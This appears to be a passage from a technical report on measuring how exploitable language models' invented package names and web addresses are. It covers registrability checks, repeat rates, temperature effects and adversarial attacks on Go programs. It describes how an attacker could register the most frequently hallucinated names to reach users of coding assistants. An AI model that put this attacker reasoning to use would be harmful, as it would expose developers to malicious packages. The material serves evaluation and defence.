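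A model that habitually gives certain false names is like one of these programs playing a fixed strategy, and the attacker's best response is to register the *k* most valuable names. A model that played perfectly would give no registrable false names, so its loss would be zero. Lisý and Bowling's test gives only a lower bound on a program's weakness, because a better opponent might win more. An evaluator's list of false names also gives only a lower bound, because an untested question may produce a more valuable name than any on the list.

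### Superhuman Go programs and their later defences

The best-known demonstration that strong average performance can hide a serious weakness comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves.

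The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Amateurs could beat this attacker easily, but it had found one thing that KataGo did badly. Human experts could learn the trick and use it against KataGo.

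Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained a new attacker against each defended program.

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The defended version never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 92% of games and needed 8% as much computing power as the defence. A different attacker found an unrelated blunder, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

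Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, which made the defender harder to beat but not safe. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move, and more when it searched fewer. An attacker they trained separately won 81% of games against a fairly shallow search, but only 4% once the defender searched 4,096 positions.

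Their third defence replaced the type of neural network inside the program, in case the old design had caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to a version of the ring attack.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that none of the defences makes new attacks impossible. The defences did force the attacker to use more resources. An evaluator who tests a fix for false names should therefore let the attacker respond to it. If a developer stops a model from giving ten known names, the score should then be the loss from the attacker's best remaining names. Removing one name would bring Model B's loss to zero at every budget, whereas removing a thousand names from Model A's output would not change its loss from a single registration.

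The Go results also suggest recording how hard the weakness was to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure flaw and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since the right opponent beats both every time. They propose measuring how much training an opponent needs to win. For false names, the equivalent is the number of queries an attacker needs to find a name worth registering.

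### Scoring the model or the whole system

Only one of the four factors in the formula, *p*(*e*), comes mainly from the model. The registry's rules determine whether an outsider can claim a name, and the user or the agent software determines whether anyone installs it. Even *p*(*e*) changes if the model can search the web. An evaluator can therefore score the model alone, holding the other factors at stated values, or score the system people use, including its tools and registry.

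The choice is part of a wider disagreement about safety testing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, criticise the common assumption that safety is a property of the model. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues more narrowly that a test of truthful answers measures something real about a model but doesn't show how a system built around that model will behave.

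The evidence on false names favours the narrower position. Yuan and colleagues ran some models both directly and inside agents, with web search in both cases. They checked every skill name against the registries and GitHub.

| Model and setting | Share of distinct names that were false | Distinct false names | Prompts with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 6.5% | 363 | 52.5% |
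| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenClaw | 25.5% | 1,193 | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenCode | 23.3% | 287 | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 49.4% | 2,982 | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.6% | 81 | 90.9% |

A model's score is a poor guide to the score of a system that contains it. GPT-5.4-mini looked much safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the models were tested alone, but it produced more than three times as many false names inside OpenClaw as it did alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced very few inside Claude Code, mostly because it hardly ever recommended anything. We can't tell how much of the change is due to the agents themselves, since OpenClaw and OpenCode also used a different search tool. These counts also don't measure how often each name recurs, which we need to calculate *L*(*k*).

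System-level fixes widen the gap because a score for the model alone would not reflect them. When Yuan and colleagues gave four open-weight models a list of ten relevant real skills with each question, the average share of false names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, with no change to the models. Even the best-defended system, however, named the right skill only about one time in six. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes another such fix, a tool that checks package names while the model is still writing its answer.

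A system score can also make the system look safer than it is. Suppose an assistant looks up each package in the live registry and drops any that don't exist. It will do well in a test where nobody has registered the false names. But once an attacker registers one, the lookup succeeds and the assistant recommends the package. A fair test has to include this registration step, for example by adding the attacker's chosen names to a private copy of the registry and running the assistant again.

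The system score is the better basis for deciding whether to deploy a product, because any losses would occur in the deployed system. The model score is still useful to a developer whose model other companies will build into their products, since the developer can't test them all. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit, found that search access and the choice of interface both change a model's output. It recommends testing the deployed interface alongside the programming interface that benchmarks normally use. Evaluators who publish both scores should use the same questions and budgets for each, so that readers can see what the surrounding system adds or removes.

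### Does the score assume an all-knowing attacker?

*L*(*k*) assumes that the attacker knows which names are worth the most. Dalvi and colleagues similarly assumed that their spammer knew every detail of the filter, but admitted that this was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* calls the assumption unrealistic and studies an attacker who must first find out how the filter behaves.

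Real attackers know less about language models too. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and see which false names come back, but only the company that runs it knows how many users ask that question. A score that doesn't account for this could make a model look dangerous because of a name that no outsider would pick out.

This is a good objection to publishing a single worst-case number, and the evaluator can address it by varying both the budget and the attacker's knowledge. To limit knowledge, the evaluator can give a simulated attacker a fixed number of queries, have it choose *k* names from the answers, and measure the loss from those names on new queries.

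The limit makes almost no difference for the two models in the example, because in 1,000 queries Model B would give its false name about ten times, and Model A has no name that is better than the rest. The limit does matter for a Model C that is like Model A except that one of its false names appears in 1 query in 10,000. An all-knowing attacker with a budget of one would register that name and reach 100 queries in a million. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries would see about 50 false names, probably not including the valuable one, and would have little reason to choose it if it did appear. On average this attacker would reach fewer than two queries in a million. With 100,000 queries, the valuable name would appear about ten times and stand out.

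There is also a case for keeping the all-knowing attacker as one of the settings. Bonneau deliberately assumes full knowledge because results from simulated attackers depend on how good the simulation is. Two teams tried to crack the same set of stolen passwords three years apart, and the second was about a hundred times more efficient because it used a better word list. An evaluator with a weak simulated attacker would likewise overstate a model's safety.

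Using one simulated attacker for every model carries a similar risk. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of 432 versions of an attack on six defended AI agents. The versions that did the most damage to one agent mostly differed from those that did the most damage to another. An evaluator should therefore collect false names from each model separately, rather than check every model against a list from one of them. The paper also reports robustness at several levels of risk instead of one. An evaluator could similarly tabulate the losses from false names for several budgets.

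An evaluator should publish the full-knowledge loss as a ceiling, alongside the loss from an attacker with a stated number of queries. When the two are far apart, as they are for Model C, the lower figure is less reliable because an attacker can close the gap by making more queries.

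## Checking whether an attacker can claim the false name

In the loss formula, *r*(*e*) is 1 if an outsider could register the false name *e* and 0 if not. Measuring it takes more than asking a registry whether a package exists, though that simple check makes it look like the easiest of the four quantities to measure. A package can be missing for reasons other than the model's mistake, the model can name an existing package that is the wrong one, and registries refuse many names that look free. When PyPI's security staff reviewed one researcher's list of 109 false names, they found that an attacker could register only 41 of them.

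The evaluator therefore has to find out two things about each name: whether it is false, and who controls it.

### One set of answers, labelled twice

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov labelled the same answers twice and got different results. In April 2026 Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to five models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions came from Spracklen and colleagues' earlier study and were split evenly between Python and JavaScript. About half were from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model had written the rest. Each model answered each question once, giving 199,840 answers at a cost of about $1,160 in API fees.

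A program then picked out the package names in install commands and import lines. Earlier versions of the paper compared these names with lists of PyPI and npm packages that Spracklen and colleagues had published with their data, and counted any missing name as false. This gave the widely quoted result that between 4.62% and 6.10% of the models' package mentions were false.

However, the lists were older than the answers, so a package published in between was counted as false even though it existed when the model named it. In version 4, from November 2026, Churilov instead checked every name against the live registries, with two checks per registry in two separate rounds. This makes it less likely that a real package is counted as false because one request failed.

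Churilov also judged each name by whether the package existed when the model produced the name. For a name produced in April 2026, a package that appeared on PyPI in March counts as real, even if the old list lacks it, while one that appeared in June counts as false. This rule matters because outsiders registered some of the false names in the following months.

The last step was to remove names that were never false package names. Some were import names, which programmers use in their code and which can differ from the name they install. Others were strings that no registry would accept as package names. Text extraction produces many of these, such as file paths and template placeholders.

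After these corrections, the five models' rates ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%. Both ends of the range fell by about a fifth, although the models' answers hadn't changed. The number of names that all five models produced fell from 127 to 104.

Churilov concludes that the five models now match the best commercial models of 2024. In that year, Spracklen and colleagues found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. But the 2024 figures used the older labelling method, so the stricter checks may explain part of the apparent improvement.

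The rates also depend heavily on the questions. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that rely heavily on well-known libraries. After allowing for import names, they found almost no false packages, so they had to add 100 prompts about niche or invented libraries to get enough false names to test their detector. One of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also in Churilov's study. A rate of 4% or 5% therefore describes Spracklen's questions, and an evaluator shouldn't assume it holds for everyday programming.

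### Correct code with no registry entry

Ember is a JavaScript framework for building web applications. Code that imports "@ember/service" works in Ember because a package called ember-source supplies that module. But npm has no package called "@ember/service", so a lookup reports that it doesn't exist. In the earlier versions of Churilov's paper, this was the most frequent false name on npm, with 55 mentions across the five models. Three other Ember modules were also on the list of names that all five models produced. Socket noticed the mistake when it reviewed the list. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) points out that a model that produces this name is writing correct Ember.

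Python has a similar problem. Programmers install the image library Pillow, for example, but import it as PIL. If nobody has published a package under a library's import name, a simple lookup makes correct code look like a hallucination.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a system that checks each package a model suggests and asks the model again if any of them looks false. The first version gave up on 79% of prompts because the model still seemed to be inventing packages after the retries. Much of this happened because the system had picked words such as "github" out of ordinary English sentences and mistaken the abbreviations that programmers give to imported modules for packages. After Raj and Sahu rewrote the part that extracts names and added a list of 24 libraries whose import and install names differ, the system gave up on about 29% of prompts. The two sets of prompts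 only partly overlapped, so the comparison is rough, but misread answers seem to account for most of the first figure.

Evaluators can start from existing lists of import names. Churilov cites one, the mapping file of pipreqs, a tool that identifies a project's required packages from its import lines.

The evaluator should also record whether each name came from an import line or an install command, because the same word can be right in one and wrong in the other. `import PIL` is correct, but `pip install pil` installs something other than Pillow. An unclaimed import name in an import line is not a false name, so it doesn't belong in a hallucination score. It can still be dangerous, because if the real package isn't installed, Python raises a missing-module error, and a user or an agent may then try to install a package of that name. The evaluator could count these names separately.

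### Wrong names that already exist

A lookup misses a false name that someone has already registered, because the labeller then marks the model's answer as correct. If an attacker registers the most valuable false name the day before the test, that name drops out of the score just as it becomes dangerous. Checking whether the name was registered when the model generated it doesn't solve this, because a name the attacker had taken by then would also count as real.

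Researchers still label names this way. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) counts a name as hallucinated if and only if it is missing from a reference list of registry packages and standard modules. Hillah and colleagues point out that if a defence looks names up in the registry and the answer key comes from the same lookup, the defence will agree with the key by construction. A perfect score would then not measure how the defence handles names that attackers have already registered.

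Raj and Sahu designed their detector to catch such names. It first checks whether the package exists on PyPI. If the package is missing, the detector looks for the name in the list of 24 libraries and flags it as false if it isn't there. If the package exists, a classifier uses ten features to estimate whether it is the kind of package a model would recommend by mistake. Eight describe the name, such as its length and its similarity to one of 15,000 popular packages. The other two, taken from PyPI's records, are how many maintainers the package has and whether it links to GitHub.

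Raj and Sahu tested the system on 300 prompts, about a third of which were meant to provoke false names. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered first, and a larger model from the same family took over when the first failed. Across both models, the detector judged 823 package mentions and flagged 179. Of the flagged mentions, 90 were of packages that already existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, and conclude that a simple lookup would have missed half of the hallucinations.

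The finding is weaker than it sounds because a single name, "pil", accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages. Without it, existing packages make up 54 of the remaining 143 flags, or 38%. Schipper looked up four of the names by hand in September 2026, and those four account for 52 of the 90 flags.

| Name the model gave | What PyPI holds under that name | What the programmer probably wanted | Flags |
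|---|---|---|---|
| pil | A long-dormant package | Pillow | 36 |
| faiss | A package with one release, from 2019 | faiss-cpu | 10 |
| tabula | A formatter for text tables, last updated in 2012 | tabula-py, which extracts tables from PDFs | 4 |
| haystack | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | haystack-ai, a framework for building AI applications | 2 |

None of these looks like a trap for people who use coding assistants, since the dated packages had their last releases years before such assistants became common. Someone who installs "tabula" will get a program that doesn't work and will probably notice. The names are still wrong, and their holders could publish something else under them at any time. But these are old name clashes, so we can learn little from them about how many names attackers have taken.

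Raj and Sahu acknowledge they did not audit all the flagged packages, so some may be legitimate. Two features from PyPI's records supply 82% of the classifier's signal, and one of them, the number of maintainers, is unreliable. PyPI's public interface shows a project's maintainers only to administrators, so the count is zero for most projects. A small, legitimate package with no link to GitHub can therefore look false. An attacker could also avoid suspicion by filling in the missing details, but Raj and Sahu did not test this.

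Hillah and colleagues' detector gives a probability instead of a yes or no. It starts at 98% for a name that is missing from PyPI. It gives 40% for a package that first appeared in the last 180 days and has had only one release. A recent package with no named author gets 30%, and one with an empty or one-word summary gets 25%. If the lookup fails, the detector labels the name "unreachable" and gives 50%.

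The researchers acknowledge that their figures for recent packages are educated guesses, and the experiment does little to test them. The extra checks raised ten flags, all for two real packages that the researchers do not accuse of anything. One test prompt had asked for one of these packages by name, so the model hadn't invented it. The researchers also count failed lookups as real packages in their answer key, a less careful choice than the one they made for the detector.

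An evaluator can use probabilities like these to decide which existing packages to inspect first, but still has to inspect them. The most direct check is to compare what the package does with what the model's answer uses it for. This would have caught "tabula" immediately. Checking the package's age would have missed it, because Hillah and colleagues' rules apply only to recent packages.

Schipper also searched a month of records from coding agents on one laptop and found 34 distinct package names. Only one was missing from the registries, a package that Schipper had written but never published. The first version of the search script also mistook three ordinary English words for package names, and all three exist as packages. One of them had no published versions, so a name that a registry reports as existing may have nothing to install. Both kinds of mistake appeared in this sample, though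 it is tiny.

### Names the registry would refuse

An attacker may be unable to claim a false name even if it is missing from the registry. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported "@opentelemetry/auto", a package that doesn't exist. The part before the slash is a scope that already holds 170 packages, so only its owner can publish there. An evaluator can check this on npm in a few seconds.

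Names without a scope are harder to check, because whether an attacker could register them depends on the registry's rules. In April 2026 Churilov sent the earlier list of 127 shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket. Mike Fiedler of PyPI replied that an attacker could register 41 of the 109 Python names. PyPI's rules against prohibited and confusingly similar names blocked the other 68, which included common words such as "git".

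Socket's review ruled out six of the 18 npm names, bringing the total to 53 registrable names out of 127, 12 of them on npm. This total combines two methods, since PyPI applied automatic rules and Socket examined the npm names by hand.

An evaluator who treated all 109 missing Python names as registrable would have overstated the number of registrable names by a factor of 2.7. The factor could be quite different for another list. Names that five models all invent are often common words or the names of well-known modules, which a registry has more reason to block. Attackers could probably register a larger share of the rarer invented names.

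Version 4 of the paper does not update the count. The 53 names come from the old list of 127, which included import names that the corrected list of 104 leaves out, so the old proportion may not apply to the corrected list. Outsiders can't repeat PyPI's part of the review because the list of prohibited names is internal. The result was valid only for April 2026, since registries add prohibitions and people register names.

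Trying to register a name would show whether an attacker can claim it, but a successful attempt would take the name and change what the evaluator is measuring. Churilov registered no names. The evaluator should instead ask the registry privately about the most important names. If the registry doesn't answer, the evaluator should record the status as unknown.

### Netcraft's test of login addresses

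For web addresses, the evaluator has to find out who holds the domain. Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, reports a small test in which researchers at the security company Netcraft asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. They made plain requests, such as saying they had lost a bookmark and needed the address. The answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains.

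Of the 97 domains, 64 belonged to the right brand and 5 to unrelated businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but not used for a real site) or had no active content. Rashid describes all 28 as open to takeover.

That is true only of the unregistered domains. A parked domain already has a holder, who may be a speculator, a criminal or the brand itself. A domain with no content may also belong to the brand, which may have bought it to keep others from getting it. The number an attacker could register is therefore between 0 and 28, and the published figures don't narrow that range.

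The 34% is a share of distinct domains, not answers, so it also doesn't support Rashid's claim that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. A wrong domain that the model gave once counts as much as a right one that it gave every time, so the share of wrong answers may be much lower. Exploitability depends on how often each domain appears, which the report leaves out.

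An attacker can control a page even when a reputable company owns the domain. Rashid describes a case in which Perplexity, an AI search engine, recommended a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. The page was on Google Sites, where anyone can build a free website on a domain Google owns. An evaluator needs a list of such hosting services, and for addresses on them should check who can claim the account or page instead of who owns the domain.

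### Unit 42's two million addresses

Unit 42 ran a much larger study in 2026, in which a software agent researched 913 brands and wrote 685,339 prompts about their websites and services. Many of the prompts deliberately exploited known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. Two small, inexpensive models from 2025 answered the prompts at three temperature settings, which control how random the output is, and produced 2.1 million distinct web addresses.

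The prompts were designed to produce false addresses, so the results can help show what kinds of false addresses models produce, but not how often ordinary users would see one. About 37% of the addresses (809,455) did not resolve, and Unit 42 sorted these by which part was false.

| False part | Share of the 809,455 addresses | Who could normally claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Path on a registered domain | 49.7% | The owner of the web server |
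| Subdomain of a registered domain | 39.5% | The holder of the domain |
| Unregistered root domain | 10.8% | Any outsider, if the ending is open to the public |

Unit 42 says it identified dead addresses through DNS, the system that translates domain names into server addresses. A DNS lookup uses only the hostname, so it can't detect a false path on a working site. Either Unit 42 also checked whether the pages existed, or the first row contains something other than ordinary false paths. This uncertainty doesn't affect the last row, which matters most here.

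A bigger problem is that Unit 42's count of domains an attacker could register is nearly three times what its own breakdown allows. It puts the count at about 250,000 and repeats that figure in its summary and conclusion. But it also says that only about 87,630 of the dead addresses had an unregistered root domain. Each address has exactly one root domain, so there can be at most about 87,630 such domains.

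The 250,000 might be a count of all distinct domains or hostnames among the dead addresses, whether or not the root was registered. But Unit 42 says it put only unregistered domains on its watch list, which doesn't fit that explanation. Unit 42 gives both figures within a few paragraphs and doesn't reconcile them.

Until it does, evaluators should treat 87,630 as the upper limit. The true number is probably well below that, because several addresses can share a root. For example, the models produced 13 addresses on a single invented domain. Even the upper limit is only about 4% of all the addresses in the study.

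As with packages, an evaluator who looked only for dead addresses would miss names that someone already holds. These include the 13,229 of the 2.1 million addresses that Unit 42's threat-intelligence systems flagged as malicious. The systems marked another 41,313 as high risk, a group that includes parked domains and adult sites. Some of the malicious addresses may be real ones that the models saw in training rather than hallucinations.

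Unit 42 decides whether a live domain belongs to a brand by comparing its registrar, registration date, registered organisation and DNS servers with those of the brand's known domains. If a privacy service hides the holder's identity, the evaluator may not be able to tell a brand's spare domain from a stranger's.

### Five labels for a false name

The checks lead to five labels, which are a working scheme, not a published standard. A "legitimate party" here means the organisation the model's answer refers to, and a "stranger" is anyone else, honest or not. The holder of "tabula" and the five unrelated businesses in Netcraft's test are therefore strangers.

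| Label | Evidence for a package | Evidence for a web address | Value of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrable | No package has the name, no one owns its scope, and the registry would accept it | The root domain is unregistered and its ending is open to the public | 1 |
| Owned by a legitimate party | The name is in the organisation's own scope | The organisation holds the root domain, and only the path or subdomain is false | 0 |
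| Already held by a stranger | A package exists, but it isn't the one the answer needs | Someone unconnected with the organisation holds the domain or page | 0, with a separate total |
| Blocked by the registry | The name is prohibited, reserved or too similar to an existing one | The ending is restricted, as with .gov | 0 |
| Unknown | The lookup failed, or the name is missing and the registry hasn't said whether it would accept it | The registration record is unavailable or hides the holder | Both 0 and 1 |

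Names that strangers hold need a separate total because *L*(*k*) measures what a new attacker could do with *k* registrations. A new attacker can't register a name that is already taken, but its current holder can use it without spending anything more. For these names, the evaluator can add up *p*(*e*) × *a*(*e*) × *h*(*e*) and report the sum as the loss if the current holders were hostile. The most frequent names are also worth checking by hand for malicious content.

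For unknown names, the evaluator can calculate *L*(*k*) twice, first with *r* = 0 for all of them and then with *r* = 1, to get a range. If the range is too wide to be useful, the evaluator can look those names up in the registry. A name whose lookup fails should also be treated as unknown until a retry succeeds.

When the attacker's budget is small, the labels of the few most frequent names matter far more than the overall accuracy of the labelling. In the earlier versions of Churilov's paper, the four most frequent npm names on the shared list were all Ember modules, according to Schipper. If all the names were equally harmful and equally likely to be acted on, a score for an attacker who could register four of them would have counted only names that no attacker could register. Evaluators should therefore rank the names by *p*(*e*) × *a*(*e*) × *h*(*e*), then check them by hand from the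 top until they have found *k* registrable names, recording the date of each check.

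## Measuring how predictable an error is

An attacker has to register a false name before the victim's assistant produces it, so the attack pays only if the model makes the same mistake again. In the loss formula, this is the factor *p*(*e*), the probability that a query produces the false name *e*. It depends on both the model and its users:

*p*(*e*) = Σ *s*(*q*) *f*(*e*, *q*), summed over all prompts *q*.

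Here *s*(*q*) is the share of queries that use the prompt *q*, and *f*(*e*, *q*) is the repeat rate, the share of repeated runs of that prompt in which the same false name returns. Suppose one false name returns in every run of a prompt that makes up one query in a million, and another returns in only 5% of runs of a prompt that makes up one query in a thousand. The second name reaches fifty times as many people.

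An evaluator can measure repeat rates but usually has to guess what users ask. It also helps to know whether a name still appears when the settings, wording or model change, since a name that does will probably appear in conversations the evaluator never tested.

### The 2024 baseline

The main evidence on repetition comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models on Python questions and 14 of them on JavaScript questions. Each of these 30 tests had 19,200 questions, from a set that Churilov reused in 2026. They searched the resulting code for install commands, then asked the model that wrote it which packages the code needed and which packages would help with the original question.

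Secondary reports often mix up the units of the results.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 576,000 | Code samples |
| 2.23 million | Package names the models gave, including repeats |
| 440,445 (19.7%) | False names among those 2.23 million, including repeats |
| 205,474 | Distinct false names |
| 5.2% and 21.7% | Average share of the names given that were false, for commercial and open models |
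| 43% and 39% | Share of the false names in a repetition test that returned in all ten runs, and in none |

Help Net Security's *Package hallucination*, for example, mentions the 576,000 code samples and then reports that nearly 20% of "these recommended packages" did not exist. The 20% is a share of the packages, but a reader could easily take it as the share of code samples that contained a false name. The totals don't give that second share, because one sample can lead to several false names. The average was about 0.76 false names per sample.

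The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of false names among the packages it mentions (5.02%) but the lowest share of answers containing a false name (2.15%). It declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of prompts that lead to at least one false package, so its 3.5% for GPT-4o in Python is not comparable with Spracklen and colleagues' 5.2%.

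Spracklen and colleagues' method may also have produced some of the errors. When they asked models which packages would help with a question, they told them to begin the reply with the name of a package, even if the task needed none. Install commands that the models wrote unprompted provide a check. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, 3.8% of the names in these commands were false, compared with 3.6% overall, so the instruction seems to have made little difference. For CodeLlama 7B, the figures were 16% and 26%.

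### Repeat rates

To test whether false names recur, Spracklen and colleagues sampled 500 prompts that had already produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The test covered only Python and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. Of the false names, 43% returned in all ten runs and 39% never returned, so most were either consistently repeated or one-offs. They also report that 58% returned more than once, which leaves 3% that returned exactly once.

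The sample over-represents persistent names. A name with a repeat rate of 90% is nine times as likely to appear in the first run as a name with a repeat rate of 10%. The 43% is therefore the share among names that appeared in the first run, and the share among all the false names a model could produce is probably much lower.

The temperature setting, which controls randomness, may also have affected the result. In their main tests, Spracklen and colleagues generated code at a temperature of 0.7 but asked for package names at 0.01, where a model gives almost the same answer every time. If they kept these settings for the repetition test, some names may have appeared ten times out of ten only because the temperature was so low. Churilov's 2026 study ran each question once, so it can't show how often a name repeats. An evaluator who needs a repeat rate for a current model should measure it at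 the settings the product uses.

A false name that recurs often on one question also isn't necessarily common across questions. In the main tests, each distinct false name appeared only about twice on average (440,445 mentions of 205,474 names), even though the researchers asked for package names twice per code sample. Many names must have come up for only one question.

### Persistence across temperatures

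Unit 42 ran every prompt at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5 and looked for invented domains that appeared at all three, which it calls "thermal hallucination persistence". The reasoning is that a name the model gives even at 0.1 is close to its most likely answer, so ordinary users will probably see it too.

Unit 42 describes the measure but gives no formula. One simple version is the lowest repeat rate across the temperatures tested. A name that appears in 90%, 70% and 20% of runs at the three temperatures would score 20%. The lowest rate is useful when the evaluator doesn't know which temperatures people use. If the product has a fixed temperature, the repeat rate at that temperature is a better measure.

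The evaluator should count addresses with the same root domain as the same name, because an attacker who registers the root domain can create any subdomain. Unit 42's models produced 13 addresses on one invented domain, which together covered both models and all three temperatures. But of the three addresses Unit 42 describes individually, one model produced one at every temperature and the other two addresses only at 0.7. Unit 42's examples are domains that somebody later registered, and it doesn't report how persistent the unregistered ones were, so we can't tell whether persistence predicts which domains attackers choose.

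Researchers measure the effect of temperature on the error rate more often than they measure persistence. In Unit 42's study, 34.6% of the distinct addresses were dead at a temperature of 0.1, 32.5% at 0.7 and 43.1% at 1.5. Spracklen and colleagues found that false package names became more common as the temperature rose, slowly at first and then sharply. At the maximum setting of 2, false names made up 31.8% of those GPT-3.5 gave. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found no significant effect of temperature in four models tested on Rust, a language whose packages are called crates.

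The error rate can stay constant across temperatures whether the model produces the same false names at each one or completely different ones. A higher temperature may even raise the error rate while making the model less exploitable, if it spreads the errors over more names. Low temperatures don't reliably remove false names. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted the models to their more probable words, the rate of false names rose slightly.

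### Persistence across rewordings

Two programmers with the same problem rarely type the same question, so a name that a model produces only for one exact wording is of little use to an attacker. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) provides two measures. Ambiguity is the share of a benchmark's questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers. Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt for a single question produce the same answer.

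Their tests show that models with the same error rate can differ greatly in how predictable their errors are, so an evaluator can't infer either measure from accuracy. On Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, they shuffled the order of the options. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% right, and their accuracy varied little. But shuffling changed Llama 2's answer on 61% of the questions and Llama 3's on only 31%. These are old models, and a model can more easily repeat a choice from a list than a name it invented, so these percentages are weak evidence about package names.

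Ganesh and colleagues left free-form answers for later work because another model would have to judge whether two answers agree. This is mostly not a problem for package names, because a program can compare them directly after allowing for the registry's spelling rules.

Their classification needs more adjustment. They call an error persistent if self-consistency is at least 0.8, and random otherwise. With ten wordings, at least nine have to produce the same answer. Suppose five of the ten wordings produce the same false package name, and the other five each produce a different answer. Self-consistency is only about 0.2, so the error counts as random, but an attacker who registered the name would reach users who asked with any of those five wordings. The evaluator should instead report the share of wordings that produce the name, averaged over several runs of each.

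Krishna and colleagues combined every coding task with every request wording in a set, and ran each combination five times. They did this to smooth out their error rates, but the same design can show how much of a name's recurrence depends on the task and how much on the wording.

Researchers use "confabulation" in nearly opposite senses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for an error that recurs however the prompt is worded, and uses "semantic illusion" for one that rewording corrects. Ganesh and colleagues note that other researchers use "confabulation" for random errors. Evaluators should avoid the word or define it.

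### Agreement between models

If several models invent the same name, an attacker who registers it can reach the users of all of them. Unit 42 calls this "cross-model hallucination consensus" and looks for domains that different models produce from the same prompt. It tested only two models and again gives no formula.

Churilov's study of five models uses two measures. The first is the number of names that all five models invented, which was 104 (the universal names). The second is Jaccard similarity, which compares two models by dividing the number of false names they share by the number of distinct false names they produce between them. It averaged 0.219 over the ten pairs. For two models with equally long lists, a similarity of 0.219 means each shares about 36% of its false names with the other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest similarity, 0.342, because they shared 344 of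 their 1,005 distinct false names.

These figures probably understate the agreement, because each model answered each question only once. Suppose each false name has a 50% chance of appearing in the answers of each of two copies of the same model. Both copies produce a given name 25% of the time and at least one does 75% of the time, so their expected similarity is only about a third. In general it is *f*/(2 − *f*), where *f* is the chance that a name appears. If *f* were 36%, two copies of one model would score 0.22, the same as the average pair in Churilov's study. Evaluators should therefore run each model twice and report its similarity with itself as a reference point.

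This affects the number of universal names even more. If each of five models has an 80% chance of producing a certain name during the test, all five will produce it only about a third of the time. The same problem affects Spracklen and colleagues' finding that 81% of distinct false names came from only one of their 16 models.

For Rust, Zheng and colleagues separated false crate names that are really modules within existing crates from the rest. Average Jaccard similarity between models was about 0.44 for the module names and 0.16 for the others, so the models agreed more on the names that Zheng and colleagues consider less likely to lead to malicious packages. Some of the agreement may come from errors in the extraction program. Five of the ten most frequent false names look like standard Rust types with a stray letter attached, which suggests that the program misread the code. Such errors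 would affect every model and make them look more alike.

Models can fail on the same questions without making the same error. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming prompts and found that 11 prompts fooled every model and 33 fooled at least 16. Many of the most effective prompts asked about a fictional package. The user had supplied the false name, so these results don't show that the models would have invented the same one.

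### Why models invent the same names

Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name or the name of one of its modules, and companies train their models on much of the same text. Models may also extend a naming convention too far, as when they treat Ember's module names as packages to install. In either case, correcting one company's model does not fix the others.

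Neither explanation has direct evidence behind it. Spracklen and colleagues' test included three GPT models, four CodeLlama models and three DeepSeek models, and most false names appeared in the output of only one model. This counts against the first explanation, because models in the same family presumably learned from much the same data. Single runs may explain part of the result, but shared data alone doesn't seem to be enough.

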